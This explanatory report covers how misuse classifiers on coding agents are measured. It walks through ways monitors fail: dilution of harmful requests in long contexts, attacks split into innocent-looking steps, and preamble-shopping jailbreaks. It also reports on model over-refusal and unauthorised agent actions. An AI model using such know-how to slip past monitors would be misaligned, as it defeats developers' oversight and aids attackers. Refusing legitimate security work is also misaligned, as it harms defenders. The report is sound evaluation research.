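# Measuring the error rates of misuse classifiers on coding agents

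## What misuse classifiers do on coding agents

A misuse classifier is an automated system that judges whether a user is getting prohibited help from an AI model and triggers an intervention if so. The developers of the most capable models run these classifiers alongside their coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop to read files, edit code and run shell commands. The prohibited help is mostly the kind an intruder would want, such as help with writing malware or breaking into someone else's network.

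Misuse classifiers stop some legitimate users and let some attackers through, partly because the wording of a request may not reveal its intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer about to patch a program or a thief who has copied one. Measuring how often a classifier gets such cases wrong requires knowing what input the classifier receives and what happens when it flags something.

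### The agent loop, and where a classifier can look

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a date parser that crashes on 29 February. The agent's model only produces text, so it acts on the user's files through tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding software to carry out an action. The first call might be to open the file `dates.py`, and the software adds the file's contents to the conversation. The model reads them and makes a second call to run the tests, which returns an error message. With two more calls, the model edits a line and runs the tests again. It then writes the user a short answer. This session, or continuous run of work between user and agent, contains four tool calls and one human message. Real sessions often contain dozens or hundreds of calls.

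A classifier can look at any of these places:

- **The user's message.** It states the aim, though in a long session it is a tiny share of the text.
- **The tool call.** Here the action is visible before it happens: a test run, say, or a scan of a stranger's server.
- **The tool output.** File contents, logs and web pages arrive here, much of it text that the user did not write and may never have read.
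- **The model's answer.** A classifier can check it while the model is still producing it.
- **The whole session.** Steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to an intrusion.

Deployed systems combine several of these. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a block can come from content the user never typed. If the repository with the broken date parser also held sample attack code as a test case, opening that file could trigger a block. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that covers prompts, tool calls and outputs.

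OpenAI has since added "activation classifiers", described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which monitor the numerical patterns inside the model as it computes rather than the text of the conversation. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

### Anthropic's classifiers on the Claude Fable models

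Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights. Fable is for the general public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes to vetted users. The current public version is Fable 5.2.

When a cyber classifier flags a request in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software usually hands the request to a less capable model, an intervention called a fallback. It re-runs the request on Claude Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives Opus 5 as the fallback model for biology flags.) The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that the request can cause another flag after the user switches back, because it is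 still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the session until they edit the message or resend it to a weaker model themselves.

Developers using Anthropic's API have to set up fallback themselves. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request returns a normal response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber". The block can come before any output or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output. With fallback on, the API also sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour.

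One flag early in a long session can send many later turns straight to the weaker fallback model. Those turns carry no fallback marker, because no classifier declined them. An analyst who counts refusals will therefore get a very different number from one who counts downgraded turns in the same logs, and both could call their result an intervention rate.

Anthropic also has no single cyber classifier with one error rate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes narrower checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which may send exploit generation, penetration testing and vulnerability scans of compiled programs to Opus 4.8 but let users scan source code. Anthropic also uses "account trust signals" in these checks to reduce false alarms. Security professionals who pass the vetting in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* face fewer blocks than other users.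 Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model, access level and date.

### OpenAI's checks in Codex and the API

OpenAI's misuse monitor for its coding agent, Codex, has two stages. A fast topical classifier first decides whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place it in a taxonomy of threats and block content in the prohibited categories. This saves computing power, since most coding has nothing to do with security, but the safety reasoner never receives cyber-related content that the topical classifier misses. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cyber-related content, so a test of the safety reasoner alone would understate how much the whole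 system misses.

The interventions have changed over 2026. In February, OpenAI routed some high-risk Codex traffic to a less capable model. For the later GPT-5.6 models, an OpenAI help page says that Codex tells the user the request needs additional safety checks, then either continues the answer or replaces it with the message "This content can't be shown". The user can choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model, and OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models through this control.

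OpenAI also applies safeguards to whole accounts. If its systems identify many of an account's recent requests as risky, the extra checks can run for a while on every request from that account, whatever its subject. GPT-6 Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In more serious cases, OpenAI may restrict an account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, suspend the account or ban it.

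OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes separate rules for the API and Codex. In the API, once suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model, and requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. If a customer labels its traffic with an identifier for each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the user involved. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI may also block individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain.

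When a provider acts on a whole account, a benign request can be delayed or blocked because of a different request. The programmer with the broken date parser may have to wait for a safety check because of something they did yesterday, or lose API access because of something a colleague did. No classifier misjudged the bug fix, so counting the interruption as a false alarm on that request would attribute the error to the wrong request, but leaving it out would hide the disruption to the programmer. A useful log records which flag led to each intervention.

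### Three safeguards that are easy to confuse with misuse classifiers

**The model's own refusals.** Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model does this in its own answer, without a separate classifier. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic's API also reports a classifier's block as a "refusal". Published refusal rates can also be mistaken for classifier results. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, but it tested the model without the production classifiers, so the remaining 8.5% is not a miss rate for any classifier. In a live system, a model that refuses never writes the harmful answer, so a classifier that checks answers has nothing to catch. A test of the complete system therefore measures the protection a user would encounter, but measuring the classifier's own contribution requires a separate test.

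**Prompt-injection detectors.** In an indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a project's documentation, to divert the agent from the user's request. The user is the victim, whereas in misuse the user seeks the harm. A prompt-injection detector and a misuse classifier may read the same tool output, and the same command, such as one that uploads a folder of passwords, could trigger either. Anthropic tests malicious use of Claude Code and resistance to prompt injection separately, and a result on one is no evidence about the other.

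**Permission classifiers** judge whether an agent's next action goes beyond what its user authorised. This differs from detecting misuse. An agent that deletes a directory without being asked has exceeded its permission, though nobody was misusing it. If a user tells an agent to write ransomware and it complies, the session is misuse even though the user authorised every action. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a permission classifier. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the misalignment monitor on Astra, which reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is acting outside the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may happen before it intervenes.

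Users can find it hard to tell these systems apart. OpenAI warns that either suspected misuse or suspected unauthorised behaviour may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious link to security. Complaints about interrupted sessions will therefore mix the two unless the logs record which system acted.

### The four basic rates

Take 10,000 sessions, and suppose that somebody has established which of them were misuse. The counts below are invented.

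| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Benign | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The **false positive rate** is the share of benign cases that the classifier flags (199 of 9,950, or 2%). The **false negative rate** is the share of misuse cases that it misses (10 of 50, or 20%). Many publications instead give recall, the share of misuse cases that the classifier flags (here 80%). **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are misuse (40 of 239, or about 17%). **Prevalence** is the share of all cases that are misuse (50 of 10,000, or 0.5%).

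People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The classifier in the table flags only 2% of benign sessions, yet five out of six flags are wrong because benign sessions far outnumber misuse sessions. On a test set with 5,000 misuse sessions and 5,000 benign ones, the same classifier with the same error rates would flag 4,000 misuse sessions and 100 benign ones, so its precision would be almost 98%. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in use unless the mix of sessions is similar.

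OpenAI reported that the safety reasoner on GPT-5.3-Codex had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on a deliberately difficult set of user prompts. That recall means a false negative rate of 22.2% on the set. The false positive rate can't be calculated from the precision without knowing how many of the prompts were benign, and the precision is not an estimate of how often Codex interrupted ordinary programmers.

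### What each error costs

A false positive stalls or downgrades the user's session. The downgrade can outlast the request that caused it, and if the agent is working unattended, nobody may be there to notice. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refused turn on the Managed Agents service ends and the session goes idle, so an agent left running overnight could lose a night's work. Security staff are probably affected most, since malware analysis and exploit validation are among the tasks that Anthropic expects its classifiers to interrupt. Cyber may be one of the harder areas, judging by Anthropic's pricing rules. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output in the categories where it measures few false positives, and as of September 2026 cyber was not one of those categories.

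A false negative gives an attacker help, and how much that matters depends on the model. In a supervised test by OpenAI, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12, with no ideas from the experts who watched. A missed session could give an attacker work of that quality if the model's own refusals also failed, while another might yield only a crude script already on the internet. Both count equally in the false negative rate. Developers fear the first kind enough to accept extra false alarms. Anthropic, for example, deliberately has its Fable classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin".

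## Deciding what counts as an error

A classifier that blocks a harmless request inside Anthropic's safety margin does what the developer intended, even though the user is wrongly refused from their own point of view. Whether that block is a false positive depends on choices the evaluator should write down before counting errors: which policy defines a correct decision, what unit to count, and which parts of the system to score. Any of these choices can change the published rate more than tenfold for the same classifier.

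### Anthropic's four categories and the safety margin

Anthropic published a policy for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 that sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses); writing an exploit | Block until it can better limit access to known good actors |
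| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly do some of the things in the prohibited category, but it prohibits them because they help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk dual-use category, legitimate and harmful work can look identical, and the difference is who is doing it and with whose permission.

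The cyber classifiers' policy doesn't cover all bad behaviour. It prohibits phishing that delivers malware, but scam emails without malware, game cheating and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets are out of scope. Separate classifiers handle some of these. If an evaluator counts every unblocked prompt in a general "cybercrime" collection as a miss, the miss rate will include cases that Anthropic never built the classifier to catch.

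Because of the safety margin, a request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one.

Blocks on benign requests in the margin should count as false positives, and Anthropic calls them that. If evaluators excused these blocks because the developer chose the threshold, the developer could excuse any false alarm by enlarging the margin. Low-risk dual use is harder to score because Anthropic expects to allow some of these requests and block others, but does not say which. Evaluators should therefore report that category separately.

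### How much the policy changes the rate

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) designed *CyberDualEval* to allow for different policies. For each of 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities, they asked ten models for an analysis of the flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that triggers it) and a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings where less work remained to turn it into an attack. The benchmark always treats analysis as safe and exploits as risky. An adjustable threshold on these ratings determines which proofs of concept a model should refuse.

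With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 analysis requests and every request for a proof of concept or exploit. The false positive rates below are calculated from these counts.

| Policy on proofs of concept | Safe requests | Safe requests refused | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse all of them | 430 | 5 | 1.2% |
| Refuse those rated 3 or 4 | 587 | 162 | 27.6% |
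| Allow all of them | 860 | 435 | 50.6% |

All three rows describe the same 1,290 runs, yet Astra's apparent rate of refusing legitimate requests ranges from almost zero in the first row to half in the last.

Whether a classifier's decision is an error also depends on the user. Blocking a proof-of-concept exploit task may be correct on an ordinary account but an error on a verified one. Anthropic loosens its safeguards for vetted organisations so that they can work on systems they are authorised to protect (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). OpenAI has a comparable access level, Daybreak Blue, which raised the share of proof-of-concept exploit tasks that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92% in OpenAI's tests.

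Policies also change over time. In August 2026 Anthropic updated its biology safeguards to make the classifier trigger on many fewer benign requests. The cyber policy can shift even if nobody edits it, because its high-risk category includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, the same request can move from high risk to low risk. Anyone reporting an error rate should therefore give the policy version as well as the model, access level and date.

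### An authorised penetration test, counted two ways

Suppose a penetration tester with a signed contract asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a client's server, and the classifier blocks the request. The block is correct under Anthropic's policy, but it is a false positive if judged by the tester's purpose, since the client had agreed to the attack and nobody would have been harmed.

One reason to score against the policy is that the classifier can't check whether a contract exists, and an attacker can claim to have one. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a request alone doesn't reliably reveal intent, so refusal decisions should be based on its technical content. They gave three leading models a request to search cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase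 the access logs. The models refused the request with one preamble and complied with another, though the actions were identical. An attacker could therefore try different preambles until one works.

Stated context also affected the models that Saebo and colleagues tested, in different directions. They added claims such as "I'm carrying out a penetration test for a client" to a 50-task subset. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but its compliance with safe ones fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the claim. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

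Scoring against the policy is also practical. Engineers learn whether the classifier does what they built it to do, and reviewers can often apply the policy using only the transcript. But the developer writes the policy, and so decides what counts as an error. A company that bans all security work can block every security professional who uses its product and still report no false positives among them.

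*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) instead scored refusals by the purpose of the request. Its 2,390 prompts came from a sanctioned competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers, so it counted every refusal as an error, whatever the developer's policy. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. That figure is dated because it comes from 2024 models answering single prompts, and it measures refusals in the models' answers rather than blocks by a separate classifier. The counting rule is still useful because it captures what legitimate users lose. But it depends on facts outside the transcript, which the competition supplied in this case. An evaluator looking at ordinary traffic would have to investigate or guess.

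Misses can also look different under the two standards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On that account, the safeguards had missed something they were supposed to block, but an attacker would have gained little. Anthropic was judging its own product, though outsiders can repeat the comparison with other models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

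Evaluators should report two sets of error rates, one measured against the policy and one against actual harm. For the policy rates, a case counts as misuse if the policy requires blocking it. For the harm rates, it counts as misuse if helping would have contributed to an attack on someone who hadn't agreed to it.

The invented 10,000 sessions from the previous section show how much these can differ. Suppose that 120 of the 9,950 harmless sessions were authorised penetration tests, which should be blocked under the policy, and that the classifier flagged 110 of them. Suppose the policy also covers all 50 misuse sessions. The original figures are in the right-hand column.

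| | Against the policy | Against actual harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate | 89 of 9,830 (0.9%) | 199 of 9,950 (2.0%) |
| False negative rate | 20 of 170 (11.8%) | 10 of 50 (20.0%) |
| Precision | 150 of 239 (63%) | 40 of 239 (17%) |

The classifier scores better on every line when measured against the policy. The 110 blocked penetration tests account for most of the difference. The policy requires those blocks, so retraining the classifier to follow it more accurately would not remove them. Publishing both columns lets a reader see whether users' work is being blocked because of a bad classifier or a strict rule.

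### Tool call, exchange, session or account

An evaluator can count errors per tool call, per exchange (one user message and everything the agent does before it replies), per session or per account. A false positive rate of 0.5% per tool call sounds tolerable. But a benign session with 100 calls gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can be enough to interrupt the work. If the errors are independent, the share of benign sessions with at least one false flag is

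1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the false positive rate per call and n is the number of calls. The chance that a single call passes is 0.995, and the chance that 100 calls all pass is 0.995^100, or about 61%. So about 39% of sessions contain at least one false flag. With 10 calls the figure is 5%, and with 300 it is 78%. To keep false flags to 1% of 100-call sessions, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one call in 10,000.

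Two developers can therefore publish very different numbers for similar classifiers. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, which isn't comparable to another developer's rate per call.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because content that caused one flag can stay in the conversation and cause another, and because some users work all day on tasks close to what the policy prohibits. Campbell and colleagues found a similar pattern among prompts. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt had also been refused, compared with 12.3% for prompts that the models answered.

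Clustering lowers the share of sessions affected, because many false flags land in sessions that already have one. Suppose nine in ten sessions have little to do with security, and their false positive rate is 0.1% per call. The tenth is security work, with a rate of 4.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but over 100 calls about 18% of sessions contain a false flag, compared with 39% if every session had the average rate. More than 98% of the security sessions contain a false flag, compared with about 10% of the others.

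Without the assumption of independence, a rate of 0.5% per call in 100-call sessions is consistent with any session rate from 0.5%, where all the flags fall in a few sessions, to 50%, where no session gets more than one. The formula shows why session length matters, but the evaluator should count the affected sessions directly.

Long sessions also give the classifier more chances to catch an attacker. If each harmful call has a 30% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the classifier will flag at least one in 97% of sessions with ten harmful calls. That estimate is probably too high when the attacker has found a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards), because a jailbreak that works on one call may also work on the others.

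Sometimes no single call is harmful. Fortune (2025) reported on an espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent. If reviewers judged each task separately, they might label all of them benign. Missing the attack then wouldn't raise the false negative rate per call, because no call would be labelled as misuse.

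Linder and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own framework, which rates one prompt at a time. Even a whole session may be too small a unit, since a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. For this reason, OpenAI assesses cyber risk by operation and campaign.

The session is usually the best unit for counting false positives, because it is close to what a wrongly flagged user loses. For misses, an evaluator also needs to look at accounts and, where the evidence allows, groups of linked accounts. The two rates can use different units if the evaluator says so. Precision needs a single unit, because it is calculated from both correct and incorrect flags.

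The logs may limit what an evaluator can count as an error. Some API requests have no lasting conversation identifier, and OpenAI says that its misalignment monitor can't join such requests into a complete run. An evaluator using the same records couldn't join them either.

### The classifier alone or the whole system

An evaluator can score a classifier alone by replaying fixed transcripts through it and comparing its outputs with the labels. This shows engineers what to fix, but not how often an attacker gets help, because the attacker also has to get past the model's refusals and any checks on the account.

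Suppose the model, tested alone, complies with 40% of misuse attempts and the classifier, tested alone, misses 25%. If the failures are independent, 10% of attempts get past both. If the model complies with every attempt the classifier misses, the figure is 25%. If the classifier catches every attempt the model complies with, it is zero. The separate scores don't show which case is true, so the two have to be tested together. In biology, OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap in failures by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers.

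Adding layers increases false alarms. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of benign requests and the classifier wrongly flags 2%, together they obstruct between 2% and 3% of benign requests.

Saebo and colleagues scored the models together with their providers' filters, and 99.5% of the 5,614 refusals they recorded on closed models came from a provider's filter or a fallback to a weaker model. A filter that acts first leaves the model no chance to refuse, so this figure doesn't show whether the models would have complied. They also counted every fallback as a refusal and stopped the run there, though in ordinary use the weaker model might have given a good answer. A study of what users lose should record fallbacks separately from outright blocks.

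The evaluator must also decide how late a flag can come and still count as a catch. In 12 of the runs that Saebo and colleagues recorded as refusals, the agent had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Eight of these came from Claude Opus 4.8, which used about 247,000 tokens on average before refusing, whereas Astra's refusals were almost all immediate. A scorer who checks only whether a flag occurred would count all 12 runs as catches, even though the attacker would have a usable file from each.

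Account checks complicate the test further, because the same prompt may pass on a new account and fail on one with a history of flags. OpenAI describes enforcement against whole accounts as "a coarse tool" and accepts that it will catch some defenders. Those cases should count toward the whole system's false positive rate but not the classifier's. A ban that follows a later review may prevent the next attack, but the session that prompted it still shouldn't count as caught.

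### A complete definition

An evaluator could write the following before collecting any data:

> The study covers sessions on one named version of a coding agent, on accounts with standard access, from 1 to 30 November 2026. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Reviewers give each session two labels. The policy label is misuse if any part of the session falls in the prohibited or high-risk category of the developer's cyber policy of 1 November. The harm label is misuse if the help served, or would have served, an attack on a system whose owner had not agreed to it. Reviewers judge sessions from the same account together, so that an attack split into harmless-looking steps still counts. The policy results list low-risk dual-use sessions separately. A false positive is a benign session in which the misuse classifier causes at least one block, warning or fallback. A false negative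 is a misuse session in which the classifier causes no block or fallback before the agent has produced something an attacker could use. The main results cover the classifier alone, on recorded sessions in which the model did not refuse. A second set covers the model, classifier and account checks together, and counts an interruption by any of them. Neither set includes permission classifiers or prompt-injection detectors.

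## Why results from chat tests do not carry over

Chat refusal tests are a poor way to estimate a classifier's error rates on a coding agent. Agent sessions differ from chat prompts in several ways, some of which can change an error rate more than fiftyfold. The appeal of chat tests is that they are public and cost less than collecting labelled agent sessions.

### What chat refusal tests measure

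The best-known tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, each a single sentence, and 200 unsafe prompts made by editing them slightly, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the model was overreacting to particular words.

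Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts into 80,000 harmless ones that other models might still refuse. They also picked out about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. They used difficult prompts because randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals. A high refusal rate on OR-Bench therefore means that a model handles borderline prompts badly, but it doesn't show how often users write such prompts.

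*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) covers the opposite error. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, with cybercrime as one of seven categories, and measures how often an attack gets a model to produce them. The set has no harmless requests, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or precision.

All three tests score a model's own answers, though an evaluator can run a separate classifier on the same prompts. Each case is usually a single prompt that states the user's intent, and the test's designers choose the share of harmful cases, which is 44% in XSTest.

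Researchers have since extended chat tests to code and to agents. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen public sets of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that let the model act through tools, such as AgentHarm, or score a complete record of tool calls, such as TraceSafe and ATBench. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that classifiers built for chat content generally perform poorly on agent benchmarks. One classifier trained for agents got better at judging whole sessions but worse at judging single steps.

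### Code and machine output

Most of the text in a coding session is code, logs and other tool output. A classifier trained on prose may misclassify it, which usually raises the false positive rate.

The clearest evidence comes from prompt-injection detectors, which screen tool output for planted instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulate office, travel, banking and customer-service work. Both benchmarks include the correct tool calls for each task. Liu replayed these calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Nobody had planted instructions in these outputs, so every flag was a false alarm. To create attack cases, Liu planted instructions in the data, replayed the calls again and labelled every output that changed as an attack.

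The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but 30.1% of benign outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a tool output that read "Password updated." Formatting caused some of these false positives. When Liu removed the field names from one set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

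The error can also go the other way. The detector Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of a mix of web pages, emails and project documentation, but only 0.9% of AgentDojo outputs. Detection rates also varied between benchmarks. With thresholds set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included BIPIA examples.

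Liu's percentages aren't estimates for any misuse classifier, because injection detectors look for attacks on the user rather than by the user, and neither agent benchmark involves much coding. But they do show that a low false positive rate on prose doesn't guarantee a low one on tool output.

A smaller test used developers' actions. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) built a system that checks each action an agent proposes, in case an attacker has taken over the agent. Fokou gave it 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and writing files. In its strictest configuration, the system blocked 18 of them. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained on prompt-injection text, although it had been 98.8% accurate on held-out examples of such text. The default configuration skips that classifier for seven kinds of action and sends them to a language model instead. It blocked none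 of the 50 but missed 3 of 280 attacks that the strict configuration caught.

Some benign agent behaviour also resembles an intrusion. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes actions by coding agents that the company's security software blocked on customers' Windows machines during a week in June 2026. Codex tried to download Python from its official website with a Windows tool that attackers often use for downloads, and when the software blocked this, it tried a second such tool. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits and execution for 28.8%. Because these are shares of hits rather than of benign actions, they don't give a false positive rate. Sophos also says the change in what its rules catch is "not large yet". But a misuse classifier that relies on the same patterns could make the same mistakes.

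Moving from chat to tools may also raise the false negative rate. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in two matched versions, one as plain chat and one with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden tool call in the tool version, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) had earlier found a similar gap in *Mind the GAP*. Gupta and colleagues tested the models' own refusals in finance, healthcare, education and law, so their results are only indirect evidence about classifiers on coding agents. The results still suggest that a developer should test a classifier on tool calls even if it catches the same requests in chat.

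### Intent spread over many steps

A chat test usually puts the whole harmful request in one prompt. An attacker using an agent can split it across many steps, which raises the false negative rate. Most production classifiers check one call at a time, according to *AgentTrust* (2026), so they may never check the parts together.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this effect on classifiers for cyber misuse. Most were probes, which read the model's internal activity as OpenAI's activation classifiers do, and the rest were language models prompted to judge the text. The test included synthetic conversations that began innocently and became openly malicious over several turns. Of 16 classifiers, 14 missed more of these conversations than of short, single-prompt attacks. The probe the researchers selected for further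 experiments missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 26.3% of the conversations. The two that did better on the conversations also flagged more than 70% of benign security conversations.

Even these attacks ended with an explicit request, whereas the group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign split its work into tasks that looked innocent. Catching that kind of attack requires judging the steps together. *SciTrace* (2026) tested a checker that examines a scientific agent's whole chain of calls. The checker caught 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed.

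### Long context

*AgentTrust* notes that a typical Claude Code session exceeds 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). An XSTest prompt is only one sentence. Longer text can raise either error rate, depending on how the classifier combines evidence from different parts of the text.

Kramár and colleagues tested this by padding short prompts with code from public repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. They used real coding requests for the benign cases and placed harmful requests before, after or among the code for the attacks. This is the closest published test of real cyber-misuse classifiers on long coding inputs, though the inputs were not agent sessions.

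| Classifier | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe (highest average over a short window) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
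| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The first probe missed nearly every long attack because averaging dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The second probe used the highest-scoring tokens, which avoids the dilution but gives every token a chance to cause a false alarm. The two probes had similar error rates on short prompts, so a chat test would not have revealed that one would miss attacks on long inputs and the other would raise false alarms. The last two classifiers handled long inputs much better, which shows that these failures are avoidable, but developers can only check whether their own classifier avoids them by testing it on long inputs.

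### Repeated decisions

In a chat test, the classifier usually makes one decision per prompt, but in a coding session it makes many. The earlier calculations showed that as decisions accumulate, the false positive rate per session rises and the false negative rate per session falls. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) accordingly defines false alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

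In Liu's data, errors add up quickly even in short tasks. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 tool outputs each. ProtectAI v2 had a false positive rate of 30.1% per output, so it flagged something in 69.1% of the tasks. An older version flagged only 3.5% of outputs, but that still affected 12.4% of tasks. If its errors were independent, the older version would raise at least one false flag in 97% of sessions with 100 outputs.

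### Rare misuse

The rarer misuse is, the lower a classifier's precision, even if neither of its error rates changes, as the earlier example of 10,000 sessions showed. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. In the test sets that also included normal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. Hijacking is far rarer than that in real use, and misuse probably is too.

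One of their own detectors looked good by a common measure: it had an 88% chance of scoring a random attacked session above a random benign one. At its chosen threshold it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of benign sessions. Its precision depends on the prevalence, π:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

If half the sessions are attacks, precision is 80%. If 2% are attacks, precision falls to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% are attacks, precision is 0.4%.

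Precision also depended on which benign sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives, which are benign cases chosen because they resemble attacks. When 2% of sessions were attacks, precision was 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The safe prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench are also hard negatives, so a false positive rate measured on them will usually be higher than the rate on ordinary prompts.

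Kramár and colleagues took rarity into account when they set their classifiers' thresholds. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on hard negatives.

### The 120-question probe of Fable 5

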